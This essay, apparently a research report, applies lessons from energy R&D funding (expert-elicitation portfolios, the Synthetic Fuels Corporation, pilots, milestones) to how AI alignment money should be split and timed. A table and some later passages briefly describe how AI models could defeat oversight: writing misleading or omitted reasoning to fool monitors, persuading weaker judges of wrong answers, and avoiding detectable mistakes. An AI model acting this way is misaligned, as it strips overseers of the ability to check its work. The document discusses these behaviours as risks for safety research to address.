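| Ten projects, each with a 10% chance | At least one success | At least two successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate assumptions | 65% | 26% |
| Two groups of five | 56% | 29% |
| One shared assumption | 45% | 31% |

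Projects that share an assumption tend to succeed together as well as fail together. So before deciding how widely to spread the money, a funder should ask whether the projects are alternatives or parts of one solution.

### Setting an energy budget with expert estimates

Energy analysts have tried to work out the best split of a research budget formally. Díaz Anadón, Baker and Bosetti, in *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, review the studies that do this. Most of them follow roughly the same steps:

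1. Use expert elicitation to estimate how likely a technology is to reach various costs, at several levels of research spending.
2. Feed the answers into a computer model of the energy system, which estimates how cheaper technology would change energy use, emissions and costs.
3. Search for the budget that gives the best expected result.

*Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) used one of the largest sets of expert estimates. About 100 experts answered surveys between 2009 and 2011, covering 25 technologies in six areas. Each expert recommended a research budget for their own area, then estimated what each technology would cost in 2030 if the government kept its current budget, or spent half, all or ten times the recommended amount. For each case, the expert gave a middle estimate, a low one with a 10% chance that the true cost would be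 lower, and a high one with a 10% chance that it would be higher.

The researchers turned these figures into probability distributions and ran an American energy model 1,200 times with different costs. They then estimated the expected result for 262,144 ways of dividing the money.

They also compared DOE's actual 2009 budget for the six areas, $2.1 billion, with the $5.3 billion that the experts recommended. The larger budget would raise the combined gain to consumers and producers by $29 billion a year in 2030 and $54 billion a year in 2050. It would cost an extra $3.2 billion a year, or $64 billion over twenty years. At the 2030 rate, the gains would cover that $64 billion in a little over two years, ignoring interest.

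| Area | DOE budget, 2009 | Experts' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil energy | $701 million | $2,850 million |
| Nuclear energy | $514 million | $1,200 million |
| Vehicles | $440 million | $650 million |
| Bioenergy | $214 million | $300 million |
| Solar panels | $172 million | $200 million |
| Energy storage | $83 million | $100 million |

The optimisation found the greatest returns in energy storage and solar panels, the two areas where the experts had asked for the smallest increases. The experts had made their recommendations without weighing one area against another, and what counts as a large project differs between areas. A funder who simply adds up the experts' requests will therefore tend to give the most to fields where big budgets are normal.

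Chan and Diaz Anadon concluded that the returns could justify spending ten times as much as in 2012. According to R&D World, an earlier report from the same research effort recommended only doubling all federal energy research, to about $10 billion a year, because the modelling suggested that returns might diminish above that level. The two conclusions imply very different budgets, but they are compatible, since returns can fall for a long time before they stop covering the cost.

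### When the experts disagree

These calculations depend on experts' estimates, and the experts disagree widely. In one survey on solar panels, experts' answers implied that costs would fall by between 0.1% and 4.7% a year from 2010 to 2030. At the lower rate, a panel would cost 98% of its 2010 price by 2030, and at the higher rate about 38%. Actual costs fell faster than even the most optimistic expert expected.

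Chan and Diaz Anadon dealt with this by choosing one representative expert for each area, the one whose cost estimates and range of uncertainty were closest to the average. This made the calculation manageable but removed the disagreement from the result. They also had little evidence on which technologies would succeed or fail together. They asked the vehicle experts about this, but not all the others, because such questions were too tiring at the end of a long survey. The team filled in most of the links itself and treated many pairs of technologies as independent, so the amount of correlated failure in the model depends largely on the team's judgement.

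Díaz Anadón and colleagues found that the best budget changed when analysts used a different panel of experts, a different energy model or a different decision method. Six studies covered both nuclear power and carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations. In two of them, money moved from carbon capture to nuclear power as the total budget grew, and in the other four it moved the other way.

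Funders can respond to disagreement between studies by spreading their money. *Too Early to Pick Winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) drew this conclusion from such disagreement, particularly on solar power and carbon capture, where research is also expensive. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) goes further for technologies that nobody can forecast reliably, saying it is often appropriate to diversify fully across all options until more information arrives.

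A second response is to look for budgets that do reasonably well whichever expert is right. Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023), in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios*, combined three panels of experts with three models of climate damage to get nine views of the future. They considered low, medium and high funding for each of five technologies, which gave 243 possible portfolios. They then discarded any portfolio that did worse than another under all nine views.

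With a tax of $125 on each tonne of carbon dioxide, only 16 portfolios remained. All 16 had high funding for solar power and for electricity from plant material, but they differed on nuclear power, carbon capture and liquid biofuels. With a $50 tax, 37 portfolios remained, and with no climate policy, 56 did, so the disagreements mattered more when governments did less to cut emissions.

This narrows the choice a lot, but the experts agreed mainly about the cheaper technologies. High funding for solar power and bioelectricity came to about $50 million a year, compared with about $417 million for all five technologies. Nuclear power and carbon capture made up $346 million of that total. So the method settled about an eighth of the largest possible budget, and policymakers still had to make the biggest decisions. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept, and their expert estimates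 date from 2008 to 2014.

### When concentrating does better

Ordinary investors spread their money because their own investment has little effect on how well a company performs. When a technology follows an experience curve, however, money spent on it makes the next dollar spent on it more effective. Spreading money across several such technologies means giving up some of this gain.

*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) studies the trade-off with a simple model that combines Wright's experience curve with Markowitz's portfolio theory. In the model, a buyer needs a fixed amount of output and can get it from two technologies in any proportion. The cost of each technology falls as its cumulative output grows, but random shocks can push it up or down.

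A version without the shocks shows the basic effect. Suppose two identical technologies have each produced one unit, cost $2 a unit, and get 29% cheaper whenever cumulative output doubles. The buyer needs two more units. If one technology supplies both, its cumulative output triples, its cost falls to $1.15 a unit and the total bill is $2.31. If each technology supplies one unit, both costs fall only to $1.41 and the bill is $2.83, which is 22% more.

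Uncertainty pulls the other way, because the buyer who picks one technology might pick the one that goes wrong. Way and colleagues assume that the buyer wants to minimise

expected cost + λ × variance of cost,

where λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. If λ is zero, the best plan puts everything into one technology. If λ is high, the best plan is a mix. For values in between, two very different plans can be almost equally good.

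Small errors in the inputs can then reverse the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the first technology gets 29% cheaper with each doubling, and the second has slightly less predictable costs. If the buyer is indifferent to uncertainty (λ = 0), the best plan is to buy only the first technology when the second gets cheaper by less than about 34% per doubling, and only the second when it gets cheaper by more than that. Few technologies have cost records good enough to distinguish 33% from 35%. If the buyer strongly dislikes uncertainty, the best mix changes gradually as the inputs change, so small errors do not reverse the answer.

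The size of the future market matters too. If buyers will need only a little more of a technology than firms have already produced, there is little left to learn, and the usual case for spreading money applies again. In another example, a cheap established technology competes with a newcomer that costs twice as much but improves faster. The newcomer should get no money unless future demand is at least twenty times its production so far.

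*Should We Give Up After Solyndra?* (Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues, 2015) takes its name from an American solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee. The paper models a choice between two clean technologies, one cheaper at present and the other with more uncertain returns to research. It finds that research on the more expensive one is worth funding straight away, and that the right amount of funding rises as its returns become more uncertain and as the small chance of a very large improvement grows. A funder can ignore a technology that turns out badly and use one that turns out well, so uncertainty about the result is partly an advantage.

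Theoretical results like these depend heavily on what the model includes. *Government Expenditure on Research Plans and their Diversity* (Ishii and Nakagawa, 2019) examines Japan's policy of concentrating research money on selected fields and concludes that spreading it evenly is better. In its model, the government funds research before it knows what it will need, and pays again if it has funded the wrong thing. But the model leaves out the main argument for concentrating, which is that an approach can get cheaper or better as it receives more money.

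### Projects that are too small to work

Some research is useless below a certain size. Solar researchers can make progress in an ordinary laboratory, while nuclear power and carbon capture usually need much larger projects. Díaz Anadón and colleagues think this is why, in many of the budgets they reviewed, solar power got whatever money was left after the large projects. They also found that tighter budgets produced less varied portfolios, in which some technologies got nothing.

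The British wave energy programme ran into the same limit in 1982. A full-size sea trial would have taken almost a whole year's renewables budget, and the council could not have funded just part of one.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and could back five projects at $20 million each, with a 20% chance of success apiece. The chance of at least one success is 67%. The alternative is ten projects at $10 million each, on separate assumptions. Whether this is better depends on what half the money buys:

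| Chance of success for a $10 million project | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 15% | 80% |

If halving a project's grant halves its chance of success, splitting grants across more projects makes almost no difference. If the project keeps three-quarters of its chance, the funder should split the grants, and if it keeps only a quarter, the funder should keep them large. Applicants know more about this than funders do, so a funder could ask each one what the project would achieve with half the money.

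### Which assumptions alignment agendas share

Alignment funders can count assumptions in the same way. The table sorts agendas only roughly, since each contains several lines of work, some of which don't rely on the assumption listed.

| Assumption | Work that relies on it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous future systems will be neural networks trained much like today's language models | Most interpretability tools, most experiments in AI control, much of learning theory | Developers switch to a different design or a different way of training |
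| The reasoning that a model writes out reflects how it reaches its answer | Monitoring schemes that read this reasoning, including some used in AI control | The model learns to write harmless reasoning, or takes the important steps without writing them down |
| A weaker judge can recognise a mistake when somebody points it out | Debate, and control schemes in which a weaker trusted model checks a stronger one | The stronger system can make a wrong answer more convincing than a right one |
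| People can understand the separate parts of a model | Interpretability | The model's computation does not divide into parts that people can describe |
| Theorems proved under simplifying assumptions will help with real training | Learning theory | The gap between the theory and real training stays too wide |

Research agendas that look unrelated can depend on the same assumption. If developers moved to a very different kind of system, grants in interpretability, AI control and learning theory could all lose much of their value at once, as work on coal liquids and shale oil did when the oil price fell. Debate and AI control have different aims, but they can also share an assumption about the judge.

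Some alignment research does not depend on how AI systems work internally. If engineers prove that a sealed test environment cannot reach the internet, the proof holds for any model inside it. Economists who study incentives for AI systems also depend less on these internal details, though they must assume that the systems respond to incentives.

How much the first assumption matters depends on when AI capable of transforming society arrives. If it arrives within a few years, it will very probably resemble today's models. In the example above, a shared assumption with a 90% chance of being true lowers the chance of a success only from 65% to 62%, so a funder who expects such AI that soon has little reason to pay extra for variety in that respect. If it takes twenty years, the assumption is much more doubtful and variety is worth far more. Two funders who agree about every proposal but disagree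 about timing can therefore reasonably choose very different portfolios.

The other assumptions don't become safer when time is short. A model could learn to write misleading reasoning next year. The assumptions also matter when developers use the finished methods. Two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning will tend to miss the same problems, so a developer gets more protection by combining one of them with a method that relies on something else, such as the model's internal workings or its actions.

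### Where the published money goes

Funders mostly publish grants by organisation, which makes it hard to see how much money depends on each assumption. The largest published grant, to Resolution, pays for several approaches, but the same founders hire the staff and decide which approaches to drop, so a management mistake could hurt all of them. Redwood Research's funding is mainly for AI control. The Alignment Project does much better at varying who does the research, with 60 grants averaging about $600,000 each. It is also more at risk of funding projects that are too small, particularly where the work needs a lot of computing power or access to the newest models.

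The largest gap in the public record is probably AI companies' in-house work. Energy analysts had the same difficulty. None of the expert surveys that Díaz Anadón and colleagues reviewed asked how different levels of private research would change the results, largely because too little was known about what firms were spending.

This gap matters to an outside funder because the goal is variety across the whole field, not within one funder's grants. If companies already pay for nine projects that share an assumption, a philanthropic funder who adds a tenth contributes very little, even if that project looks like the best one available. A funder whose ten grants all rest on one assumption could still make the field more varied if nobody else was working on it.

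### The case for concentrating alignment money

Alignment research may improve with investment, much as a technology does on an experience curve. Interpretability researchers build software that the next project can use, train newcomers, and learn which experiments are a waste of time. If this effect is strong, ten people working on one agenda will get further than ten people spread across ten agendas. Analysts have measured the effect for solar panels, but nobody has measured it for alignment, so a funder has to guess its size. In the model of Way and colleagues, a small error in such a guess can completely change the best plan.

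Experienced people are also scarce. A funder that wants to back ten agendas may find capable leaders for only four, and the other six grants would then go to weaker teams. It could be better to fund only those four until more leaders are available.

Short timelines strengthen both points. An unfamiliar agenda with three researchers is a bit like the expensive new technology in the energy model, which was worth funding only if it had a lot of growth ahead of it. If only a few years are left, the agenda may never catch up with one that has had hundreds of people working on it.

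Needing several projects to succeed is another reason to concentrate funding. Many researchers expect safety to come from several imperfect safeguards working together. Interpretability tools could, for instance, make the monitoring schemes more useful by checking whether a model's written reasoning is honest. If a funder needs both to work, spreading money over projects that rest on unrelated assumptions can lower the chance that both succeed, as in the example of needing two successes.

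### The case for unfamiliar approaches

An unfamiliar approach can be worth funding even when it is much less likely to work. In the earlier example, a project that relied on a separate assumption and had a 2% chance of working added as much as an eleventh familiar project with a 10% chance. That result depended on the familiar projects' shared assumption having a 50% chance of being true. If the assumption had a 90% chance, the unfamiliar project would need about an 8% chance of working to match the familiar one.

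Most people qualified to review come from the larger and better-known agendas, so a funder that follows average scores will probably drift towards familiar approaches without deciding to. Resolution's founders think this narrowing has already happened. They have an interest in saying so because they raise money to reverse it, but anyone can check the claim by trying to count the assumptions.

Very small chances of success are hard to estimate. In the example, a project with a 2% chance is worth backing and one with a 0.2% chance is not, but no reviewer can reliably tell them apart. Some approaches are also unfamiliar because competent people looked at them and found nothing. Funders can limit their losses by starting with small grants, since many of these agendas, like solar research, can make progress with a few people and little equipment. At the Alignment Project's average of $600,000,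 ten such grants would cost $6 million, less than 4% of the grant to Resolution. If none produced anything, the field would have lost little, and if one did, the funder would then have to decide whether to concentrate on it.

A funder could also record, next to each grant, the one or two assumptions that, if false, would make the project fail, with a rough probability for each. Adding up the money that depends on each assumption takes an afternoon, and several funders could pool their lists. AI companies could join in by sharing roughly how many people they have on projects that depend on each assumption, without revealing any research results.

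## Deciding when to spend

Once a funder has chosen an approach, it has to decide when to start paying for it and when to scale it up, and these decisions can be years apart. A few researchers can start on an idea for several hundred thousand dollars, so a funder can begin early and lose little if the idea fails. Scaling up may take a hundred times as much money, and most funders want to know more before they commit it. But learning more takes time, and the answer may come too late to be useful.

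American energy officials in the late 1970s thought they had no time to learn more first, so they scaled up their programmes almost as soon as they started them.

### Crisis spending on fossil fuels

After the oil shocks, Congress gave DOE's fossil energy office very large budgets from 1978 to 1981. According to the National Research Council, over 73% of that money went to technologies for making liquid and gas fuels from coal and oil shale. Managers tended to save time by skipping the pilot plants where engineers usually find faults.

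The $6.0 billion spent on the fossil programmes of 1978–86 returned 57 cents per dollar, while the $4.5 billion spent on those of 1986–2000 returned $1.64 per dollar.

The early programmes differed from the later ones in more than haste. The later programmes mostly worked on other problems, such as burning coal more cleanly and getting more electricity from natural gas, so the collapse in oil prices hurt them less. Their managers could also learn from the earlier mistakes. But the early programmes did worse despite having several more years to show a return.

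The National Research Council blamed the way the programmes were run as well as the oil price. It found that large, accelerated programmes such as coal liquefaction were extremely risky and, like other federal technology programmes, prone to cost overruns. It also concluded that forcing technologies into use before they were economic had not worked. It preferred DOE's approach by 2001, which was to test at bench and pilot scale before any demonstration and to share costs with industry throughout.

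### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that would work like an investment bank and help private firms build commercial plants. Congress wanted the country to be able to produce 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992 (Rothberg, 1983, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*). The corporation could commit up to $88 billion over twelve years, starting with $20 billion.

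The plan assumed that oil would keep getting more expensive. Time magazine later reported that some experts had expected imported oil to reach $60 a barrel by the end of the decade.

The targets would have been very hard to meet even at that price. In Resources' *The death of synfuels*, the energy economist Hans Landsberg estimated that one plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5–4.5 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year and need around 4,000 workers. Nobody had built a plant like that, and the 1987 target required ten. The 1992 target required forty, at a total cost of $140–180 billion by his estimate.

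The crash programme also started slowly. The corporation did not have a full board until August 1982. It received proposals from more than 90 groups and rejected most of them as too weak or too immature. It signed its first letters of intent in December 1982, thirty months after the Act. Two months later, Rothberg thought that reaching 30,000–60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6–12% of the target, would be a major achievement.

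By then the reasons for the programme were disappearing. In the spring of 1982 Exxon pulled out of the Colony oil shale project in Colorado, whose estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion. According to Resources' *Synfuels*, the project's oil would have cost around $100 a barrel, which was too expensive even if the price of oil rose to $60, as some people expected. Oil prices began to fall in the middle of that year, and other companies withdrew from projects too. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984 and voted to close the corporation the next year. It shut on 18 April 1986, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*.

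A few of the plants that the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation or the Department of Energy (DOE) had backed were built. The Cool Water plant in California, which made electricity from gasified coal, seemed to be working well in early 1986. A shale plant in Colorado had serious technical trouble. The owners of the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas, abandoned it in 1985, leaving DOE with the plant and a $1.5 billion loan it had guaranteed.

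The programme's slowness probably saved the government a lot of money, because the oil price fell before the corporation had committed most of its budget. The corporation's preference for price guarantees also helped. Under these, the government promises to make up the difference if a plant's fuel sells for less than an agreed price, so it pays nothing until the plant produces fuel. Resources noted that the government could therefore lose money only on loans and loan guarantees, as it did at Great Plains.

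Landsberg thought the main mistake was to aim for a quantity of fuel when the country most needed information. The corporation's board had partly come to the same view. In February 1982 it decided to support a variety of processes, so that private firms could later copy the ones that worked. But it still planned to learn by building commercial plants, which was expensive, and Rothberg expected reliable results to take another five to seven years.

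### Budgets that followed the oil price

Energy research budgets in other rich countries also rose after 1973 and fell sharply in the 1980s. The OECD reported in 2026 that its members' public energy research budgets had only recently returned to their 1981 level, although total government research spending nearly tripled in real terms between 1981 and 2024.

The fall in oil prices was only one cause of the decline in public energy research spending. The OECD also blames the retreat from nuclear research after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and fading hopes for fusion. In the United States, the Department of Energy's research budget peaked in fiscal 1979, before oil prices began to fall.

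Still, budgets that rise and fall with a crisis are largest just after the shock, when researchers know least and everyone is competing for the same engineers, and they shrink by the time those engineers have some experience. But the OECD traces part of the science behind today's solar and wind industries to the surge. Solar panels could start small, and researchers had decades to improve them before anyone needed them in bulk. The coal plants had to be huge from the start and were supposed to pay off within a few years.

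Alignment research has no equivalent of the oil price for funders to follow, but donations to it may still rise and fall with the value of AI companies, which is a poor guide to how much research is needed.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of producing something worth $400 million. Its expected benefit is $80 million, so funding it straight away loses $20 million on average.

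Now suppose that a $10 million pilot would show in advance whether the project will work. Four times out of five the funder learns that it won't, and stops. One time in five the funder goes ahead and makes $300 million. The average result is

−$10 million + 20% × ($400 million − $100 million) = $50 million.

The idea is no more likely to work than before. The funder gains because it no longer spends $100 million on the failures.

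The pilot takes time, however. If the delay halves the payoff to $200 million, the average gain falls to

−$10 million + 20% × ($200 million − $100 million) = $10 million.

The example assumes that the funder stops after a bad result, that the full project costs the same either way, and that the pilot is always right. Real pilots are sometimes wrong, so the table shows what happens if the pilot is wrong equally often for good and bad projects and the funder always acts on its result.

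| How often the pilot is right | Average gain if delay costs nothing | Average gain if delay halves the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $36 million | $0 |
| 80% | $22 million | −$10 million |
| 70% | $8 million | −$20 million |

Even an unreliable pilot is worth running if there is plenty of time, but a pilot has to be very accurate to justify a delay that would do serious harm.

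The better the project's chances, the weaker the case for a pilot. With a 60% chance of success, a funder gains $140 million on average by going ahead at once, but only $50 million by running the pilot first if the delay halves the payoff. So a crash programme is right when the idea is promising and delay is costly. Congress believed that delay on synthetic fuels would be costly, but the idea was not promising.

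A funder can also start the pilot and the full project together, and abandon the project if the pilot fails. Suppose it has spent $30 million on the full project by the time the pilot reports. With a 20% chance of success and no delay, the average gain is

−$10 million − $30 million + 20% × ($400 million − $70 million) = $26 million.

Starting the full project without waiting for a pilot, while keeping the option to stop early, is worse than running the pilot first if delay does no harm, but better if delay halves the benefits. This approach suits alignment research better than power stations because an alignment grant mostly pays salaries and computing bills as they fall due. A funder who stops early keeps the rest of the money, whereas a half-built coal plant is worth very little.

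A pilot only provides information about the technology. Even a perfect pilot plant in 1978 would not have helped DOE predict the price of oil in 1986. Alignment experiments on today's models have a similar limit, since more capable models may behave differently.

### A staged plan for coal liquids

Some economists recommended spending in stages at the time. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* (1981), Weitzman, Newey and Rabin criticised the "crash program" mentality, which treated launching a huge industry as a single yes-or-no decision. They asked instead whether liquid fuels from coal looked promising enough to justify spending a little more to learn about them.

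Economists estimated that coal liquids would cost $44 a barrel when oil cost $30. They assumed that $10 billion of subsidies would pay for three to five full-size plants, each using a different process, and that the country could then build an industry producing 1 million barrels a day. The plants would settle much of the uncertainty about the fuel's cost, which the economists put at about $10 a barrel either way, but would not make the fuel cheaper on average.

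On these assumptions, a government that could stop at any point should start even if it expected coal liquids to cost as much as $11 a barrel more than oil in 1990. A government that could decide only after spending the whole $10 billion should start only if it expected a gap less than half as large. The right to stop along the way was therefore worth at least $5.50 a barrel.

The gap in 1980 was $14, so the plan made sense only if the gap would narrow by at least $3 in ten years. That would happen if oil prices rose by more than 1.5% a year after inflation and only the price of coal rose with them, or by more than 3.2% a year if half the cost of coal liquids rose with oil. Weitzman and colleagues thought such increases were plausible and recommended starting. But they said the government should drop coal liquids if the results were bad, or even if the outlook failed to improve for some time.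 They thought coal liquids would probably not be worthwhile.

They added that the government should not start at all if it expected oil prices to stay flat. Prices fell instead. A government following their plan would have made the same wrong guess about oil as Congress, but would have had a reason to stop long before spending $10 billion. A companion paper, *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981), gives the general rule for funding research that a sponsor can review at every step.

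### The case for doing alignment research later

The alignment field has its own debate about timing, which began when many researchers expected human-level AI to be decades away. In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that much of the work on these risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its future, should wait.

Ord compared planners to short-sighted people, who see a threat more clearly as it gets closer. Somebody who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later find that it addressed the wrong problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that newer tools would have made the work much easier. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

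He made exceptions for work that pays off more the earlier it happens:

- finding out that the field is heading in the wrong direction
- training and education, because people then have longer to use what they learn
- recruiting, because newcomers recruit others
- research with many steps that researchers cannot do at the same time

He was least sure about the last of these. Examples from business suggested that such chains need at most a couple of years' head start.

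Ord was right that it is hard to see ahead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist in 2014, so nobody could have aimed research at its weaknesses. But he relied on surveys in which the typical expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and waiting has less advantage if it arrives sooner.

### The case for preparing for an early deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. If it comes soon, only the people working on safety now can help, so each of them makes a bigger difference than if it comes late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

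He divided the future into AI within twenty years ("soon") and AI in the fifty years after that ("later"). He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done, so that doubling the work always adds the same amount to the chance. An extra year of work is then worth half as much if the field will do twice as much work in total. This gives

value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = A × B × C

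where A is how likely "soon" is compared with "later", B is how well today's researchers can aim at the "soon" problem compared with the "later" one, and C is how many times more work the "later" problem will get in total.

A handful of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these medians make work aimed at the near deadline worth about 3.3 times as much as work aimed at the later one, even though the near deadline was much less likely to be correct.

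Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption about growth, in which extra work today permanently increases future work by the same percentage. The "later" problem was then about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the true value to be between the two results. Multiplying the lowest individual estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153, so the medians should not be given much weight.

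The formula is still useful with newer numbers. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord put the chance of AI transforming society within five years at about one in five. If "soon" now means the next five years, A is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, almost the same as in 2015. With B still at 1.5, work on the near deadline is worth more if the "later" problem will get at least 2.7 times as much work in total. At a constant rate of work, a deadline fifteen years away allows three times as much as one five years away. Without growth in the field, then, the comparison is close and slightly favours the near deadline. Growth strengthens the case for the near deadline, unless today's work causes that growth.

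### How fast to spend a fund

A donor with a fixed pot of money must also decide how much of it to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022) model this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. It can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, or invest the money and spend it later. The funder tries to make the best use of the money before human-level AI arrives, without knowing when that will be.

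They concluded that funders should spend 5–35% of their capital each year, and estimated that funders were then spending 3% at most. The table shows the average rate they recommended for 2022–2030, with a range where their text gives more than one figure.

| How hard it is to make AI safe | Even chance of arrival by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
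| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the deadline is near but slower spending if it is far away, probably because the funder then does better to save until it can afford enough research to make a difference. When the problem was hard and the deadline distant, the best schedule beat a steady 4% a year by less than 2%, so a funder who believes those conditions hold need not worry much about the spending rate.

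Cook and Corlouer warned that their model handles research by other people poorly, which matters a lot because AI companies do so much of it. They also held some inputs constant over time, such as how quickly extra spending loses its effect. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a rival model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if powerful AI is close. In both models funders should spend faster if powerful AI is closer, but the models differ by a factor of up to seven on how much faster.

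Actual spending has risen a lot since 2022. The more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 would be about 25% of the $4 billion pot that Cook and Corlouer assumed. The pot has probably grown too, so the true rate is likely lower.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts cover a wide range of dates. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known people who expect rapid AI progress, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Both forecasts come from Ord's March 2026 essay, and either man may have changed his forecast since.

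According to Forethought, waiting for the forecasts to converge will not solve this, because the uncertainty will probably last until the changes are already happening. Planning only for the median date would also be a mistake. In Ord's case, a funder who did so would be unprepared for AI in 2029 and would pass up slow projects that would be valuable if AI takes until 2045.

Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk lean too far towards short deadlines. If AI takes another nine years, he expects the leading companies, the politics and perhaps the technology to be different, so methods tailored to today's models could lose much of their value. Wiblin reported in August 2026 that Ord wants a balanced portfolio but accepts that work for short deadlines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

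### When AI can do the research

The strongest new argument for waiting is that AI may soon do much of the research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

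A funder can work out roughly when waiting is better. Suppose a study costs $1 million today and AI will do it for $250,000 in two years. By waiting, the funder can buy four studies for the price of one, but gets nothing if transformative AI arrives first. On Ord's forecast the chance of that is under 10%, and on Kokotajlo's about 27%. The funder can therefore expect at least 3.6 useful studies on Ord's forecast or 2.9 on Kokotajlo's, compared with one today. In general, waiting wins if

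(how many times cheaper the study gets) × (chance that the deadline has not passed) > 1.

A study may be less useful if it is funded two years later, because researchers have less time to build on it. If it is half as useful, waiting still gives more useful research per dollar when the cost falls to a quarter, but not when it falls by only a third. So waiting makes sense for work that AI will soon do much more cheaply, but not for work where the saving is modest.

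Waiting also changes what money can buy. Today even a rich funder may not find enough experienced researchers to hire. Once AI can do the work, the funder can pay for computing instead. This could still be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is about the size of an average Alignment Project grant.

One serious problem with leaving the research to AI is that the same tools speed up the development of more powerful models, which brings the deadline closer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that faster progress was creating new dangers, and said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If AI makes all research four times faster, alignment researchers gain no time on the developers they are trying to keep up with.

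The other problem is that some alignment work is hard to check. A computer can verify a proof, and an engineer can see whether a training run has crashed, but there is no quick test of whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right. Wiblin reports Ord's concern that models are getting better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate. The areas of alignment research where people most need AI to be right will probably be the last it takes over.

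### What to start now and what to scale later

Some work has to start before AI gets cheaper, because it takes years however much money is available. A doctorate takes several years, and a new organisation or research field often takes longer to become productive. A funder who waits for a clear sign that powerful AI is close will be too late to train anyone. Ord's 2014 essay and the case for an early deadline agree on this point.

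Research on how to check AI's work also has to come early. If developers are going to hand alignment research to AI systems, they first need a way to tell good results from merely plausible ones, and they cannot safely leave the job of developing one to the systems they are trying to check. A funder therefore has a good reason to pay now for research on debate and other methods for supervising AI on hard tasks, even if it expects AI to do most other research by 2029.

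Funders have more reason to delay projects that need a lot of routine expert labour, such as explaining by hand what thousands of parts of a model do or writing long proofs about software. A funder can pay a few people to work out the method on a small case and hold back the large sum until AI can do the rest, or until the pilot shows that the method is not worth extending. The exception is a method that protects models people are using now.

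Money held back is only useful if the funder can spend it quickly. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that powerful AI is about to arrive. In their model, a funder who could spend 10% of its money in the last six months did 36% better than one with no warning, and one who could spend 20% over the last year did 56% better. A funder who expected a warning also did best by spending faster beforehand. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had billions of dollars and still took thirty months to sign its first letter of intent. Alignment funders can approve a grant in six weeks, but the money will do little in a six-month emergency unless the teams to receive it already exist.

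## Deciding when to stop

Running a pilot or spending in stages is only useful if the funder stops when the results are bad. Energy officials sometimes knew that a project was failing but could not end it because somebody else controlled the money.

### How a go/no-go milestone works

A go/no-go milestone is a result, agreed in advance, that decides whether a project continues. For a coal gasifier, it might be running for 1,000 hours without a blockage by the end of the second year. If the gasifier meets the milestone, the funder makes the next payment. Otherwise the project ends, unless somebody with the authority to continue it makes a new case for doing so.

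The National Research Council recommended in 2001 that DOE set such targets, including intermediate ones, at the start of every development and demonstration project. It also wanted DOE to put them in its budget requests, so that Congress would know what it was paying for and when a project had missed a target.

Setting the target early matters because the usual advice about money already spent can go wrong. Economists say to ignore it and compare only the cost of finishing with the value of the finished project. Suppose a plant would be worth $500 million and engineers expect it to cost $400 million. The funder spends $200 million, and the engineers then say they need another $400 million. Finishing still looks worthwhile, so the funder spends another $200 million, and the engineers again say they need $400 million. Each decision was right on the figures available, yet the funder has spent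 the whole original budget and is no closer to a plant. It ignored the fact that the engineers had been wrong twice. A spending limit agreed at the start, or a new estimate by outsiders, would have forced it to take those errors into account.

### Magnetohydrodynamics

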